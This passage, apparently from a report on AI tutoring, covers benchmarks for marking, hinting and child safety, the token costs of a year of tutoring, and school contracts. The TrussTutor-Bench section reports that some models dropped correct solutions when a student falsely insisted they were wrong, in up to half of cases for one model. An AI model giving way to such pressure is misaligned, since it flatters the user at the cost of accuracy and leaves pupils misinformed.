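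Current models do far better on a test of harder material. *SAGE* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, uses scans of handwritten undergraduate work in mathematics and computer science. For each piece, the model receives a list of possible deductions and selects those that apply. The score averages the share of real errors the model caught and the share of correct work it left alone, so a marker who never deducted anything would get 50 per cent. Vals AI also publishes the cost of each run. Some results from November 2026 follow.

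| Model | Accuracy | Cost of the whole test | Average time per piece of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.3% | $69.08 | 88 seconds |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.5% | $20.17 | 50 seconds |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.8% | $3.93 | 112 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 89.3% | $1.55 | 197 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.0% | $39.10 | 81 seconds |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.4% | $1.41 | 48 seconds |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.2% | $0.85 | 14 seconds |

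GLM 5.3 Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored within about two points of Claude Opus 5.5 at one forty-fifth of the cost. Differences that small are mostly noise, since the scores for each subject have standard errors of several points. Adding one sentence that told models to be strict changed some scores by up to 4.5 points, more than the gap between the top five models.

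The cheap models achieve their results partly by generating more text. Haiku used about 45,000 tokens for each piece of work and Opus about 26,000. The extra time doesn't matter when a teacher leaves homework to be marked overnight, but a pupil will not wait three minutes for a reply. A tutor would also rarely have a ready-made list of the mistakes a pupil might have made. The ten best models all missed real errors more often than they marked correct work wrong, and a pupil whose mistake goes unnoticed may well repeat it.

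### Standing by a correct answer

Pupils also doubt correct work. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 200 problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. They turned verified solutions into imitation student work, some of it correct and some with one planted error. Every model caught at least 90 per cent of the planted errors and named the faulty step. This task was easier than it sounds because the error was almost always in the first or second step.

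The researchers then gave the models correct work with a message from the student, who insisted that it was wrong and that friends, the professor and the answer key all disagreed. Some models agreed with the student even on problems they had already solved themselves. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution in 1.6 per cent of those cases, while GLM 5.3 Flash, which had marked homework well for $1.55, did so in 50 per cent. Together, the three open-weight models agreed with the student 35 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the ten proprietary models.

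Skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of how often a model confirmed correct work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5 per cent of the problems, the second-best result, but confirmed correct work only 78 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in Epoch AI's example of a 725-fold price fall, solved only 64.5 per cent, the fewest of any model. Newer models in a cheap line can also do better than older ones in an expensive line. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed correct work 90 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

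The researchers tested only one wording of the complaint and ran each model once, with different reasoning settings for different models. They never asked neutrally about correct work, so some models may simply be too ready to find fault. They did not record prices, but they warn that if only paying students or institutions can get the more reliable models, the quality of feedback will also depend on money.

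### How much help to give

A tutor who explains every step can leave the pupil with nothing to work out. In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested whether models hold back at the right times, using transcripts of online mathematics tutoring for American pupils in grades 2 to 7 (roughly ages 7 to 13). Experienced teachers marked moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem easier and asking the pupil to do more of the thinking. The researchers cut the transcripts at these moments and had a model write the tutor's next three replies, while another model played the pupil. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the model's replies did what the teachers thought the moment needed, without helping too much.

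Each model responded to 520 such moments twice, once with a plain prompt that contained only the instruction to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and once with a guided prompt that explained the trade-off between support and challenge. The table gives the share of moments that each tutor handled well.

| Tutor | Support, plain prompt | Support, guided prompt | Challenge, plain prompt | Challenge, guided prompt |
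|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 85.8% | 20.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 83.1% | 8.5% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.3% | 88.5% | 15.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% | 77.3% | 4.6% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18.1% | 73.8% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| Human tutors | 45.8% | | 18.2% | |

With the plain prompt, models mostly explained and rarely challenged the pupil. GPT-5.4 mini with guidance did better on both measures than Claude Opus 4.8 without it, so the prompt mattered more than the model. The guidance costs a tutoring company very little because it qualifies for the discount on cached input. Larger models still did better than smaller ones when both had guidance, especially at challenging pupils, but the best performers took more than ten seconds on average to reply.

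The human tutors' low scores do not show that models tutor better than people. Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary from the non-profit institute behind the test, notes that the teachers had looked for moments where the tutoring could have gone better. The judge was a Claude model, so a preference for its own family's style may partly explain why Claude models scored highest at challenging pupils. The judge was also less reliable at detecting challenge than support.

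Cheap and expensive models also score close together on Scale Labs' *TutorBench*. It grades explanations, feedback and hints in six subjects, including calculus and biology, against criteria written by experienced tutors. A model loses many points if it gives away the answer when the pupil wanted a hint. Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 51.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 about 54 and GPT-5.4 Pro 56.6, though Muse Spark was well ahead at 68.6. Scores are low partly because Scale Labs kept only questions on which at least three of five leading models had scored under half. The newest models on the list date from spring 2026.

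Strong models often give away the answer too. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) found that GPT-5 often revealed the full solution. The paper also describes an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, trained specifically to respond to mistakes, that beat two earlier tutoring models on most measures. Similar training could help a company that wants to keep using a small, cheap model.

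Cheap models do less well in language teaching. In *Which LLM do you think is best for language learning?*, Knight and Edgell (2026) report results for nine models on 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning activities and giving feedback. Scores ranged from 50.7 per cent for Mistral's Magistral Small to 85.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The best model could cost about 100 times as much to run as a cheaper one, but the gain in quality was not always proportionate. In *L2-Bench*, Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) found that even the large models scored only 70 to 73 per cent on the hardest tasks.

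Models also did worse on tasks about younger learners, beginners or classrooms with few resources, and their answers often relied on pupils having reliable internet and being able to direct their own study. Knight and Edgell ask whether AI works best for learners who already have advantages. If it does, cheaper tokens alone would not narrow the gap between pupils, because those with the least help would get the weakest tutoring from the same model.

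### Errors over a whole lesson

Nearly all of these tests score single replies or short exchanges, and small error rates add up over a lesson. If each reply is correct with probability p, and errors are independent of each other, the chance that a lesson of n replies contains no errors is:

P(no errors) = pⁿ

If a model's replies are each 98 per cent likely to be correct and errors are independent, the chance that a lesson of 20 replies contains no errors is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. For a model with 99.8 per cent accuracy, it is about 96 per cent. A pupil who has 100 such lessons in a year would meet at least one error in about 33 of them with the first model and in about 4 with the second. On a benchmark of 200 questions, the two models would differ by about four answers, which would be hard to tell from chance.

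The calculation assumes that an error in one reply does not change the chance of an error in the next. That is doubtful in a real conversation, because the model receives its own earlier replies each time and may build on a mistake. It may also get the same topic wrong repeatedly. At 98 per cent accuracy, 100 lessons contain 2,000 replies and about 40 errors, whether or not the errors cluster. If each error fell in a different lesson, 60 lessons would be free of errors. If the errors came in groups of 20, filling two whole lessons, 98 would be. Clustering therefore leaves more lessons free of errors but concentrates the errors in a few, and a pupil in one of those may come away with a thorough misunderstanding.

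A cheap model's replies may also get worse as a lesson goes on. Macina and colleagues compared models' replies with those of real teachers, using a scoring model that rated guiding questions above finished answers. In short dialogues, it rated Llama 3.2 3B's reply above the teacher's 64 per cent of the time, the same as for LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching. In longer dialogues, Llama's figure fell to 45 per cent, while LearnLM's was 66. A cheap model that does well in a short test could therefore be a worse choice for a half-hour lesson.

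### Models small enough for a phone

Where internet access is poor, a pupil may need a model that runs on the device itself. Lelièvre and colleagues put the limit for phones at roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters, but Google designed the slightly larger Gemma 3n E4B for phones, tablets and laptops. It scored 64 per cent on the Pedagogy Benchmark, compared with 28 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters need a graphics card that costs thousands of dollars.

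Lane and Kageler (2026) tested newer small models as tutors in *CSTutorBench*. They wrote 17 scenarios in which a middle-school pupil programs a virtual robot by dragging blocks together, and scored the replies of 11 models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the replies first, and a person reviewed every judgement. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, with about 4 billion parameters, scored 72 per cent overall, compared with 50 per cent for the previous generation's model of that size and 89 per cent for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

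The small Gemma 4 was nearly as good as the large one at giving a hint without the solution (75 against 81 per cent), but much worse at saying only true things about the robot and its blocks (71 against 94 per cent). Each of the 17 replies could earn two points for accuracy. The small model lost 10 of the 34 points, so between five and ten of its replies contained a false or misleading statement. The large model lost two points, on one or two replies. If even one reply in 17 were wrong, a 20-reply lesson would be free of errors only about 30 per cent of the time.

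This is a hard test, because block-based programs are rare in training data and most of the scenarios involve a bug. A model small enough to run on a phone may be more accurate on fractions. Lane and Kageler also found that size alone was a poor predictor of quality. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 9 billion parameters, scored 79 per cent, while a 120-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored 73 per cent. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss scored only 6 per cent for hints, because it almost always gave the solution. A revised prompt raised the scores of 10 of the 11 models, by 11 points on average.

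### Unsafe requests from children

A tutor for children must also respond well when a pupil asks for something dangerous or confides in it. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) tests whether models refuse unsafe or age-inappropriate requests from children. It began with a chatbot that a middle school had used. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider set of risks with 500 prompts and measures how often a model's response is unacceptable. Failure rates across seven leading models ranged from 2 to 58 per cent.

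Those totals are only a rough guide for schools. In four of the twelve risk areas the user is a child, such as one who is emotionally dependent on the model or treats it as a therapist. The other eight concern people who want to use a model to exploit children. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues also do not penalise needless refusals, so a model that declined to explain puberty to a biology class would lose no marks. The judgements are uncertain too. When a second parent re-marked 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78 per cent of the time.

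*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) focuses on children aged 7 to 11 who ask the questions themselves. Models' scores rose by 9 to 47 per cent when the wording suggested a child was speaking, and by a further 10 to 30 per cent when the instructions gave the child's age. Safety varied across languages, and quality fell by up to about one point on a five-point scale in longer conversations. A company that sells tutoring to schools can add the pupil's age to its instructions at almost no cost, but a child who uses a parent's account on a general chatbot may get answers meant for an adult.

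## Cost calculations: a year of AI tutoring for one pupil

Estimating a school's bill from benchmark prices requires counting the tokens in a lesson. In this example, a pupil has three half-hour sessions a week for 36 school weeks, or 108 sessions a year. In each session the pupil writes 20 messages of 50 tokens, and the tutor answers each with 150 tokens. Every request also starts with the company's standing instructions, called a system prompt, which take up 1,500 tokens, or about 1,100 words on how to teach and what to refuse. The timetable is invented, and each number in it can be changed.

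### Counting the tokens

With n exchanges in a session, a system prompt of S tokens, pupil messages of u tokens and replies of a tokens, the totals for one session are:

input = n(S + u) + (u + a) × n(n − 1)/2

output = n × a

The first part of the input is the system prompt and the pupil's new message, which the software sends in each of the n requests. The second part is the conversation so far. The first request includes no earlier exchanges, the second includes one and the last includes n − 1, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 exchanges of u + a tokens each.

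Each of this pupil's sessions uses 20 × 1,550 + 200 × 190 = 31,000 + 38,000 = 69,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. Over 108 sessions, that comes to 7.45 million input tokens and 0.32 million output tokens. The table shows their cost at the rates Anthropic and OpenAI list in late 2026.

| Model | Input | Output | One pupil for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (cheap) | $0.75 | $0.16 | $0.91 |
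| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 (middle) | $14.90 | $3.24 | $18.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (top) | $59.62 | $12.96 | $72.58 |

All of these models charge five times as much for output as for input, so a year of tutoring with any of them costs 9.07 times its input price per million tokens. A model priced at $1 for input and $5 for output, for example, would cost $9.07 for the year. The highest price is still changing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version's prices as $10 and $50, at which the same year of tutoring would have cost $90.72.

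### Reasoning, caching and longer sessions

The sum so far assumes that the model answers straight away. If it generates 1,000 reasoning tokens before each reply, yearly output rises from 0.32 million to 2.48 million tokens, and the $9.07 check figure rises to $19.87. (This assumes that the software does not send the reasoning back with later requests.)

Caching lowers the cost of repeated input. Of the 69,000 input tokens in a session, only 5,350 are new (1,550 in the first request and 200 in each of the other 19). The remaining 63,650 repeat the start of an earlier request. Anthropic's cheapest caching for Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Sol, and with either model caching reduces the cost of the year from $18.14 to $5.37. Output rises from 18 to 60 per cent of the bill, so a company that already caches saves more by shortening the tutor's replies than by shortening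 its instructions.

| Version | Cheap | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic sum | $0.91 | $18.14 | $72.58 |
| With caching | $0.30 | $5.37 | $20.11 |
| With 1,000 reasoning tokens per reply | $1.99 | $39.74 | $158.98 |
| With reasoning and caching | $1.38 | $26.97 | $106.51 |
| 40 exchanges per session | $2.68 | $53.57 | $214.27 |
| 40 exchanges, with caching | $0.68 | $11.26 | $40.52 |

Doubling the length of a session nearly triples the bill without caching and slightly more than doubles it with caching. A company that doesn't cache would save money by ending a long conversation and starting a new one, but the new conversation wouldn't include what the pupil had said.

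The cached figures are the best case. Anthropic's cheaper caching option lasts five minutes, so if a pupil spends six minutes on a hard problem, the tutoring company must pay to save the whole conversation again. Caching for an hour avoids this but costs twice the input price instead of 1.25 times. The table also assumes that every model will cache requests as short as 1,500 tokens; OpenAI's minimum is lower than that.

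Several smaller factors can raise the total. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later models split text differently and may use up to 35 per cent more tokens for the same passage, which could raise the top model's cost from $72.58 to about $98. A school system's privacy rules may require processing in a particular region. Anthropic charges 10 per cent more to keep processing within the United States, and OpenAI charges the same premium for processing in a chosen region. Both companies charge $10 per thousand web searches, so one search per session would add $1.08 a year, more than Haiku's token bill.

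Anthropic charges half price for requests that don't need an immediate response, which suits marking homework or writing the next day's practice questions but not live conversation.

### Speaking instead of typing

Voice is the most expensive of these choices at OpenAI's prices. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for an active session with its GPT-Live voice model and $0.02 a minute on standby. If all 30 minutes count as active, a session costs $1.50 and the year costs $162, nine times the basic bill for the middle text model.

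Speech takes up about 16 minutes of the half hour. *LLMersion* (2026), which describes a language tutor that runs on a home computer, cites a listening speed of 183 words a minute. At that speed, the 20 replies in our half hour take about 12 minutes and the pupil's messages about four. If OpenAI billed the other 14 minutes as standby, the year would cost about $118.

In August 2026, Google listed much lower prices for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, a preview voice model. It charged $0.005 per minute of incoming audio and $0.018 per minute of speech the model produces. If the microphone stays open for the full half hour and the model speaks for 12 minutes, a year costs about $40, not counting any charge for reprocessing earlier parts of the conversation. Voice would matter most for pupils who can't yet read or type well, but even this cheaper service costs more than twice as much as a mid-range text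 model.

### A working tutor's token counts

Real products can use many more tokens than the invented session. In *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale*, Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026) measured a tutor for a graduate seminar at their university. Each question went to three copies of the model. One read the lecture video's transcript, one read the student's code and one read the lesson's aims. A fourth call merged their answers. The four calls together used 6,671 input tokens and 767 output tokens per question, compared with averages of 3,450 and 150 in the invented session.

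The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, priced at $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, so each question cost $0.0039. At 15 questions on each of 45 class days, a semester cost $2.63 per student. The hypothetical pupil asks 2,160 questions a year. With the same token counts per question, that would cost about $45 on GPT-6.2 Sol, two and a half times the basic estimate.

Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides turned reasoning off because it slows replies. They judged that a student would find a four-second wait natural but would stop asking questions in a busy class if each answer took ten seconds. To see how the wait grew with demand, they replayed about 100 real questions with up to 50 requests in progress at a time. At 40 requests, the median wait was 9.3 seconds on Google's standard service and 3.9 seconds on a priority service. The priority service costs 1.8 times as much,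 which raises the semester's bill to $4.79.

### A school and a million pupils

Token charges have no volume threshold, so the yearly bill rises in proportion to the number of pupils. For a school of 1,000 pupils, the basic calculation gives a yearly bill of $907 with the cheap model, $18,144 with a middle one and $72,576 with the top one. For a million pupils, the bills are $0.9 million, $18.1 million and $72.6 million, though a large buyer might negotiate a discount. Pupils who never log in cost nothing, so if only 200 of the school's 1,000 pupils used the tutor, the middle model would cost $3,629.

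Reply speed depends on how many pupils are waiting for a reply at once, which is far fewer than the number in a session. If the 1,000 pupils spread their sessions evenly over a 30-hour school week, 50 would be working with the tutor at any time. Each would send a message about every 90 seconds and wait about four seconds for a reply, so only two or three requests would be in progress at once. The standard service handled that load with a median wait of under five seconds. Replies could slow down when a teacher tells a class of 30 to begin together, because at 30 simultaneous requests the median wait was 7.0 seconds on the standard service and 3.7 seconds on the priority service.

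A million pupils on the same timetable would have about 2,200 requests in progress at once, 44 times as many as in the largest test. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides expect the priority service to cope with a university of 25,000 students because it draws on Google's worldwide capacity, but they are extrapolating from 50 requests.

A buyer can also reserve computing capacity. The seven units in the test cost $18,900 a month, or $1,890 per student for a class of 40 over a semester. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides suggest reserving them only for the 90 or so hours a month when classes meet, which would cut the cost to an eighth. But the rates they list require a commitment of at least a month, so the saving depends on finding a company that sells capacity by the hour.

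A school system could also run an open-weight model on its own machines. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026) describes a university mathematics assistant that ran on the university's computers for $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, based on an internal charge of $0.37 an hour for each graphics processor. At those rates, the invented pupil's year would cost 42 cents. The saving was large in November 2025, when the comparison models included GPT-5 at $1.25 and $10. There is now little or no saving compared with Claude Haiku 5.5, which would cost 91 cents for the year without caching and 30 cents with it, and would not require the school system to maintain machines.

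### What human tutoring costs

The hypothetical pupil receives 54 hours of tutoring a year. At £35.29 an hour, the average British rate for an online tutor, the same number of hours of one-to-one lessons would cost £1,906. That rate comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025), which reports a trial on Eedi's mathematics platform. *LLMersion* uses a lower floor of $10 an hour, at which the year would cost $540.

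Family spending is another measure of what tutoring costs. *LLMersion* cites official Korean figures of 248,000 won per student per month for English tutoring alone, or nearly 3 million won a year, and reports 8,438 yuan a year for Chinese households that buy tutoring. Neither figure includes the number of hours bought, so they don't give an hourly price. The paper estimates that five years of daily practice with its home system costs less than one year of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription, or $240.

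The LearnLM Team's study also has a rare breakdown of staff and token costs for the same lesson. Expert tutors supervised LearnLM as it chatted with pupils aged 13 to 15, and had to approve or rewrite every message before it was sent. To estimate how many pupils a tutor could handle, the researchers ran a separate simulation with six tutors. Six other people played the pupils and kept opening new conversations until each tutor could no longer cope.

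| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Conversations at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Token cost per session | none | £0.0037 |
| Total cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

Tokens account for 0.4 per cent of the cost of a supervised session, so a tutoring company that got them free would save less than half a penny per session. Eight replies at the study's token counts and prices actually cost about £0.006, but the difference is negligible. The AI reduced the cost of a session by 13.6 per cent, entirely by letting a tutor supervise more pupils.

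The per-session saving is probably too rough to plan a budget on. The simulation measured the point at which a tutor became overwhelmed, and few people could work at that pace all day. The researchers also say they can't tell from the trial how much time tutors saved, because tutors switched between supervising and ordinary tutoring within the same hour. If the simulation is right, 2.3 pupils share a tutor's hour without the AI and 3.5 share it with the AI. Over 54 hours, that costs £829 per pupil without the AI and £544 with it. The saving is larger per hour than per session because supervised sessions lasted longer, and it isn't clear whether the extra minutes taught pupils more or just slowed them down.

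*AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, reserves the term "high-impact tutoring" for teaching led by a live person. It accepts software that teaches pupils directly as a form of extra practice, but says the effect depends as much on how teachers or parents fit the software into a pupil's work as on the software itself. If that is right, a school that dropped the supervisor would still have to budget for some adult time, although one teacher with a class of 30 costs far less per pupil than a tutor checking every message.

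### Tokens beside the other costs

The next table compares the token bill with a school's other costs. Staff time is priced at $47.64 an hour, which is the British tutor's rate converted at $1.35 to the pound, the exchange rate implied by the LearnLM Team's figures. The laptop and internet prices are round assumptions, and a school should replace them with its own. The table omits the software company's charge for design, support and profit because it depends on the contract.

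| Item | How the figure arises | Per pupil per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Middle model, basic sum | $18.14 |
| Device | $300 laptop over four years, a tenth of its use | $7.50 |
| Internet connection | $60 a year, a tenth of its use | $6.00 |
| Safety checks | Cheap model reads every exchange; staff spend five minutes on one alert | $4.13 |
| Teacher training | Six hours a year, shared among 30 pupils | $9.53 |
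| Supervision | One adult for 30 pupils, 54 hours | $85.75 |

Supervision costs more than everything else combined, even with 30 pupils to one adult. If a teacher would be in the room anyway, the school spends no extra money, but the time still comes out of another lesson. Staff time also makes up most of the cost of the safety checks. Having Claude Haiku 5.5 read each exchange with 500 tokens of instructions costs about 16 cents a year, and the remaining $3.97 for the checks pays a person to look into a single alert.

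Tokens are the main cost when they cost more than all the other items combined. In the basic calculation, this happens when the input price is above the total of the other costs divided by 9.07. With 1,000 reasoning tokens per reply, the divisor is 19.87.

| Setting | Other costs | Threshold, basic sum | Threshold, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing laptops, no extra staff time | $27 | $2.99 | $1.37 |
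| One adult supervises 30 pupils | $113 | $12.45 | $5.68 |
| Laptop and connection bought only for tutoring, no extra staff time | $149 | $16.39 | $7.48 |
| A tutor approves every message for 3.5 pupils | $762 | $84 | $38 |

For typed tutoring on laptops that a school already owns, tokens are therefore the main cost only above about $3 per million input tokens. The middle models, at $2, are below that threshold, though tokens still make up 40 per cent of their total cost. Claude Fable 5.2, at $8, is well above it, and tokens make up 73 per cent of its total. Caching raises the threshold to about $10 for a model with the middle models' discounts. If an adult supervises the class, no model in the price table reaches the threshold in the basic calculation, and only the top model does when reasoning is included.

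The cost of equipment matters most where pupils have none. *Part VII*, a passage about AI tutoring written from within Khan Academy, described $30 a year per pupil as a possibly significant share of education spending in poorer countries. It predicted that computing costs would fall tenfold within a few years and a hundredfold within five to ten, leaving devices and internet access as the only real limits. The cheap model's bill of 91 cents is already a thirty-third of $30. A laptop and a connection bought only for tutoring would cost $135 a year on the assumptions above, and cheaper tokens would not reduce that.

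Tokens are still the main cost for some uses. At OpenAI's full voice rate, a year of tokens costs $162, more than all the other items combined, even when those include adult supervision. A top model that reasons before each reply costs nearly as much without caching. Tokens are also the main cost when a pupil uses a free app at home on a family phone, because the family has already paid for the phone and the connection and nobody supervises. In the supervised classroom, though, a further tenfold fall in the price of the cheap model would save only 82 cents out of about $114 a year.

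## Contracts and free offers: what schools and governments pay

Few schools buy tokens. Most buy licences for a finished product or accept a free version of one, so they gain from cheaper tokens only if the product's maker passes the saving on. School prices have mostly fallen since 2023, though a few have risen, and the declines have been far slower than the fall in the price of using a model that reaches a given benchmark score.

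### Three products since 2023

Khanmigo's price has fallen furthest. Khan Academy launched the tutor in March 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4 and charged a fee to offset the model's cost, according to Tech & Learning's *What Is Khanmigo?*. In November 2023 it cut the price for school districts from $60 to $35 per pupil per year, crediting engineering work that had reduced its computing costs, according to THE Journal's *Khan Academy Cuts District Price of Khanmigo AI Teaching Assistant* (2023). Cheaper tokens probably helped too, because OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo that month at a third of GPT-4's input price. Khan Academy now charges American schools $10 per pupil per year for up to 1,000 pupils. The price has therefore fallen sixfold in about three and a half years, or roughly 40 per cent a year, which matches Zhu's quality-adjusted index but is far from Epoch AI's thirteenfold.

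The $10 plan also saves Khan Academy staff time. Khan Academy's *Find the best plans for your schools* lists the same lessons and AI tools for small and large buyers, but small buyers get training videos and email support, add their own pupils to the system, pay by credit card and accept the terms as written. Districts with more than 1,000 pupils get live training and a price that Khan Academy doesn't publish. The price for families has not fallen. In *Harnessing GPT-4 so that all students benefit*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, gave the price for individuals in November 2023 as $4 a month or $44 a year, and the price tracker Toolradar's *ChatGPT vs Khanmigo* still listed $4 a month in November 2026.

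It is less clear which model a school gets for its money. In *Update Khanmigo's AI Model*, a post on Khan Academy's support site, a user reports that Khanmigo names GPT-4.1 as its model. The user asks Khan Academy to switch to the newer GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1 per million input tokens at the time, compared with $2 for GPT-4.1. Models often misidentify themselves, so this is weak evidence. Khan Academy also uses more than one supplier. Its *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* (2026) describes new Khanmigo features that run on Google's Gemini models.

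If Khanmigo's main model is now GPT-4.1, its input price has fallen fifteenfold, from $30 to $2 per million tokens, while the school price has fallen sixfold, from $60 to $10. Khan Academy hasn't necessarily kept the difference. At GPT-4's launch prices, the hypothetical pupil with three sessions a week would have used about $243 of tokens a year, four times the $60 licence. On GPT-4.1, the same pupil would use about $17.50 without caching, still more than the $10 licence. Khan Academy can cover its token bill only if most pupils use Khanmigo much less than that, if caching removes most of the cost, or if donors pay the rest.

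Spending on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for universities and other institutions, is better documented because state universities have to disclose it. LAist, a Los Angeles news organisation, found in public records that California State University (CSU) paid $1.9 million for 40,000 users for the first half of 2025, then $15 million for 500,000 users for the following year, or $30 per person. The renewal, which Local News Matters (2026) reported in May, costs $13 million a year for three years and covers more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff, or about $24 per person. CSU's price per person fell by about a fifth in a year.

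CSU pays for everyone, including people who never log in. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47 per cent of its students and staff had activated an account by September 2026, so CSU pays about $52 a year for each activated account. The University of California, Davis issues licences only to faculty and staff who request one and have a budget to charge. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* puts the price at $144 a year, down from $240. At the new price, use of the basic models is unlimited, but each person gets five long research queries and three images a day, plus 100 credits a week to use on advanced models, coding help or anything beyond the daily allowance.

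Google has held its main AI price steady while adding more to the product. Many schools use Workspace for Education, its package of email, documents and classroom software. Every edition includes the Gemini app for free, according to Google's *Gemini is your AI assistant for education*. Schools that want higher limits and what Google calls premium models can buy an add-on, Google AI Pro for Education. Google used to sell one version at $20 per user per month and a fuller one at $30, but merged them at $20 in August 2025. The add-on raises the monthly limit on generated images from 5 to 300, for example, and allows 500 spreadsheets built or edited by AI, which the free edition doesn't offer.

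At the same time, Google raised the price of Education Plus, a paid edition of the whole package, from $5 to $6 per user per year. It also stopped giving buyers one free staff licence for every four pupil licences. A school with 1,000 pupils and 100 staff would now pay $6,600 a year instead of $5,000, an increase of 32 per cent. Google says the new prices reflect its investment in features.

| Product | Earlier price | Latest price | Change | What else changed |
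|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, per pupil per year | $60 (2023) | $10 | −83% | Less staff support for small buyers |
| Khanmigo, individual, per month | $4 (2023) | $4 | None | Newer models for some features |
| ChatGPT Edu at CSU, per person per year | $30 | $24 | −19% | Three-year term |
| ChatGPT Edu at UC Davis, per licence per year | $240 | $144 | −40% | New limits on advanced use |
| Google AI Pro for Education, per user per year | $240 | $240 | None | Includes features that cost $360 |
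| Workspace Education Plus, per user per year | $5 | $6 | +20% | No free staff licences |

These are list prices or averages over a whole contract. Google gives volume discounts on its AI add-on, so large buyers may pay less. The price gap between buyers is bigger than most of the price changes over time. Google's add-on costs ten times as much per person as CSU's contract, largely because CSU bought half a million licences in one purchase and only half the holders have activated theirs.

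### Free offers

OpenAI offers ChatGPT for Teachers free to verified staff of American schools. When it announced the plan in November 2025, it promised free use until June 2027, as Langreo (2025) reported in *Education Week*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers* now gives the end date as June 2028. After that, OpenAI may start charging, but it says it aims to keep the plan affordable.

The plan includes OpenAI's flagship model, file uploads, web search and shared workspaces. Pupils can't use it, but teachers may use it with pupils' data under a privacy agreement that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI doesn't train its models on these conversations by default. Automated systems check them for safety, and authorised employees and contractors can read stored conversations to investigate abuse. Authorised employees can also read them to fix faults. Google promises that staff won't review data from its paid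 education add-on and that it won't train models on that data.

By 2028, a district that relies on the free plan will have lesson material, shared projects and staff habits tied to it. At the UC Davis price, keeping the plan would then cost a district with 1,000 teachers $144,000 a year. OpenAI has already extended the offer once, which suggests that it values the users more than the revenue for now, but it has no obligation to do so again.

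Google's offer to college students leads more directly to a charge. Students in the United States who sign up by 31 December 2026 get a year of its AI Pro plan free, then pay $19.99 a month, or about $240 a year, unless they cancel, according to MacRumors' *College Students Can Get a Free Year of Google AI Pro* (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google is giving students a free year of Gemini Pro* says the free plan in more than 140 other markets is the lesser AI Plus, which has twice the usage limits of the free tier. Students must give a payment method when they sign up. They must also be at least 18, which excludes nearly all school pupils, and use a personal Google account, which is not covered by the data terms a university negotiates for its own accounts.

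### Government programmes

Governments can buy access for pupils whose families wouldn't pay for it. Estonia and England have published enough about their programmes to compare costs and progress. The table also includes El Salvador's agreement with Elon Musk's company xAI, and CSU's contract. CSU's contract covers more people than the other two programmes with published budgets, Estonia's and England's, have reached so far.

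| Programme | Planned reach | Money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, AI Leap | 20,000 pupils in the pilot year | €4 million, half from the state and half from companies | Expanding to vocational schools |
| England, AI tutoring tools | Up to 450,000 pupils | £2.88 million from the state for development | Seven of the eight chosen suppliers remain |
| El Salvador, Grok in schools | More than a million pupils | No price in xAI's announcement | Two-year rollout, due to end in late 2027 |
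| California State University, ChatGPT Edu | 533,000 students and staff | $39 million over three years from the university | Renewed in May 2026 |

Estonia's AI Leap gives upper secondary pupils an app that OpenAI and the University of Tartu built on ChatGPT. Apolitical, a network for public servants, reports that a pupil who asks for an essay on Greek gods first gets questions, such as what the essay is for. The developers test the app against 19 criteria that Estonian educational psychologists wrote, and adjust it when it falls short. OpenAI is not allowed to train its model on pupils' conversations. The app directs pupils who seem to be in trouble to Estonian support services.

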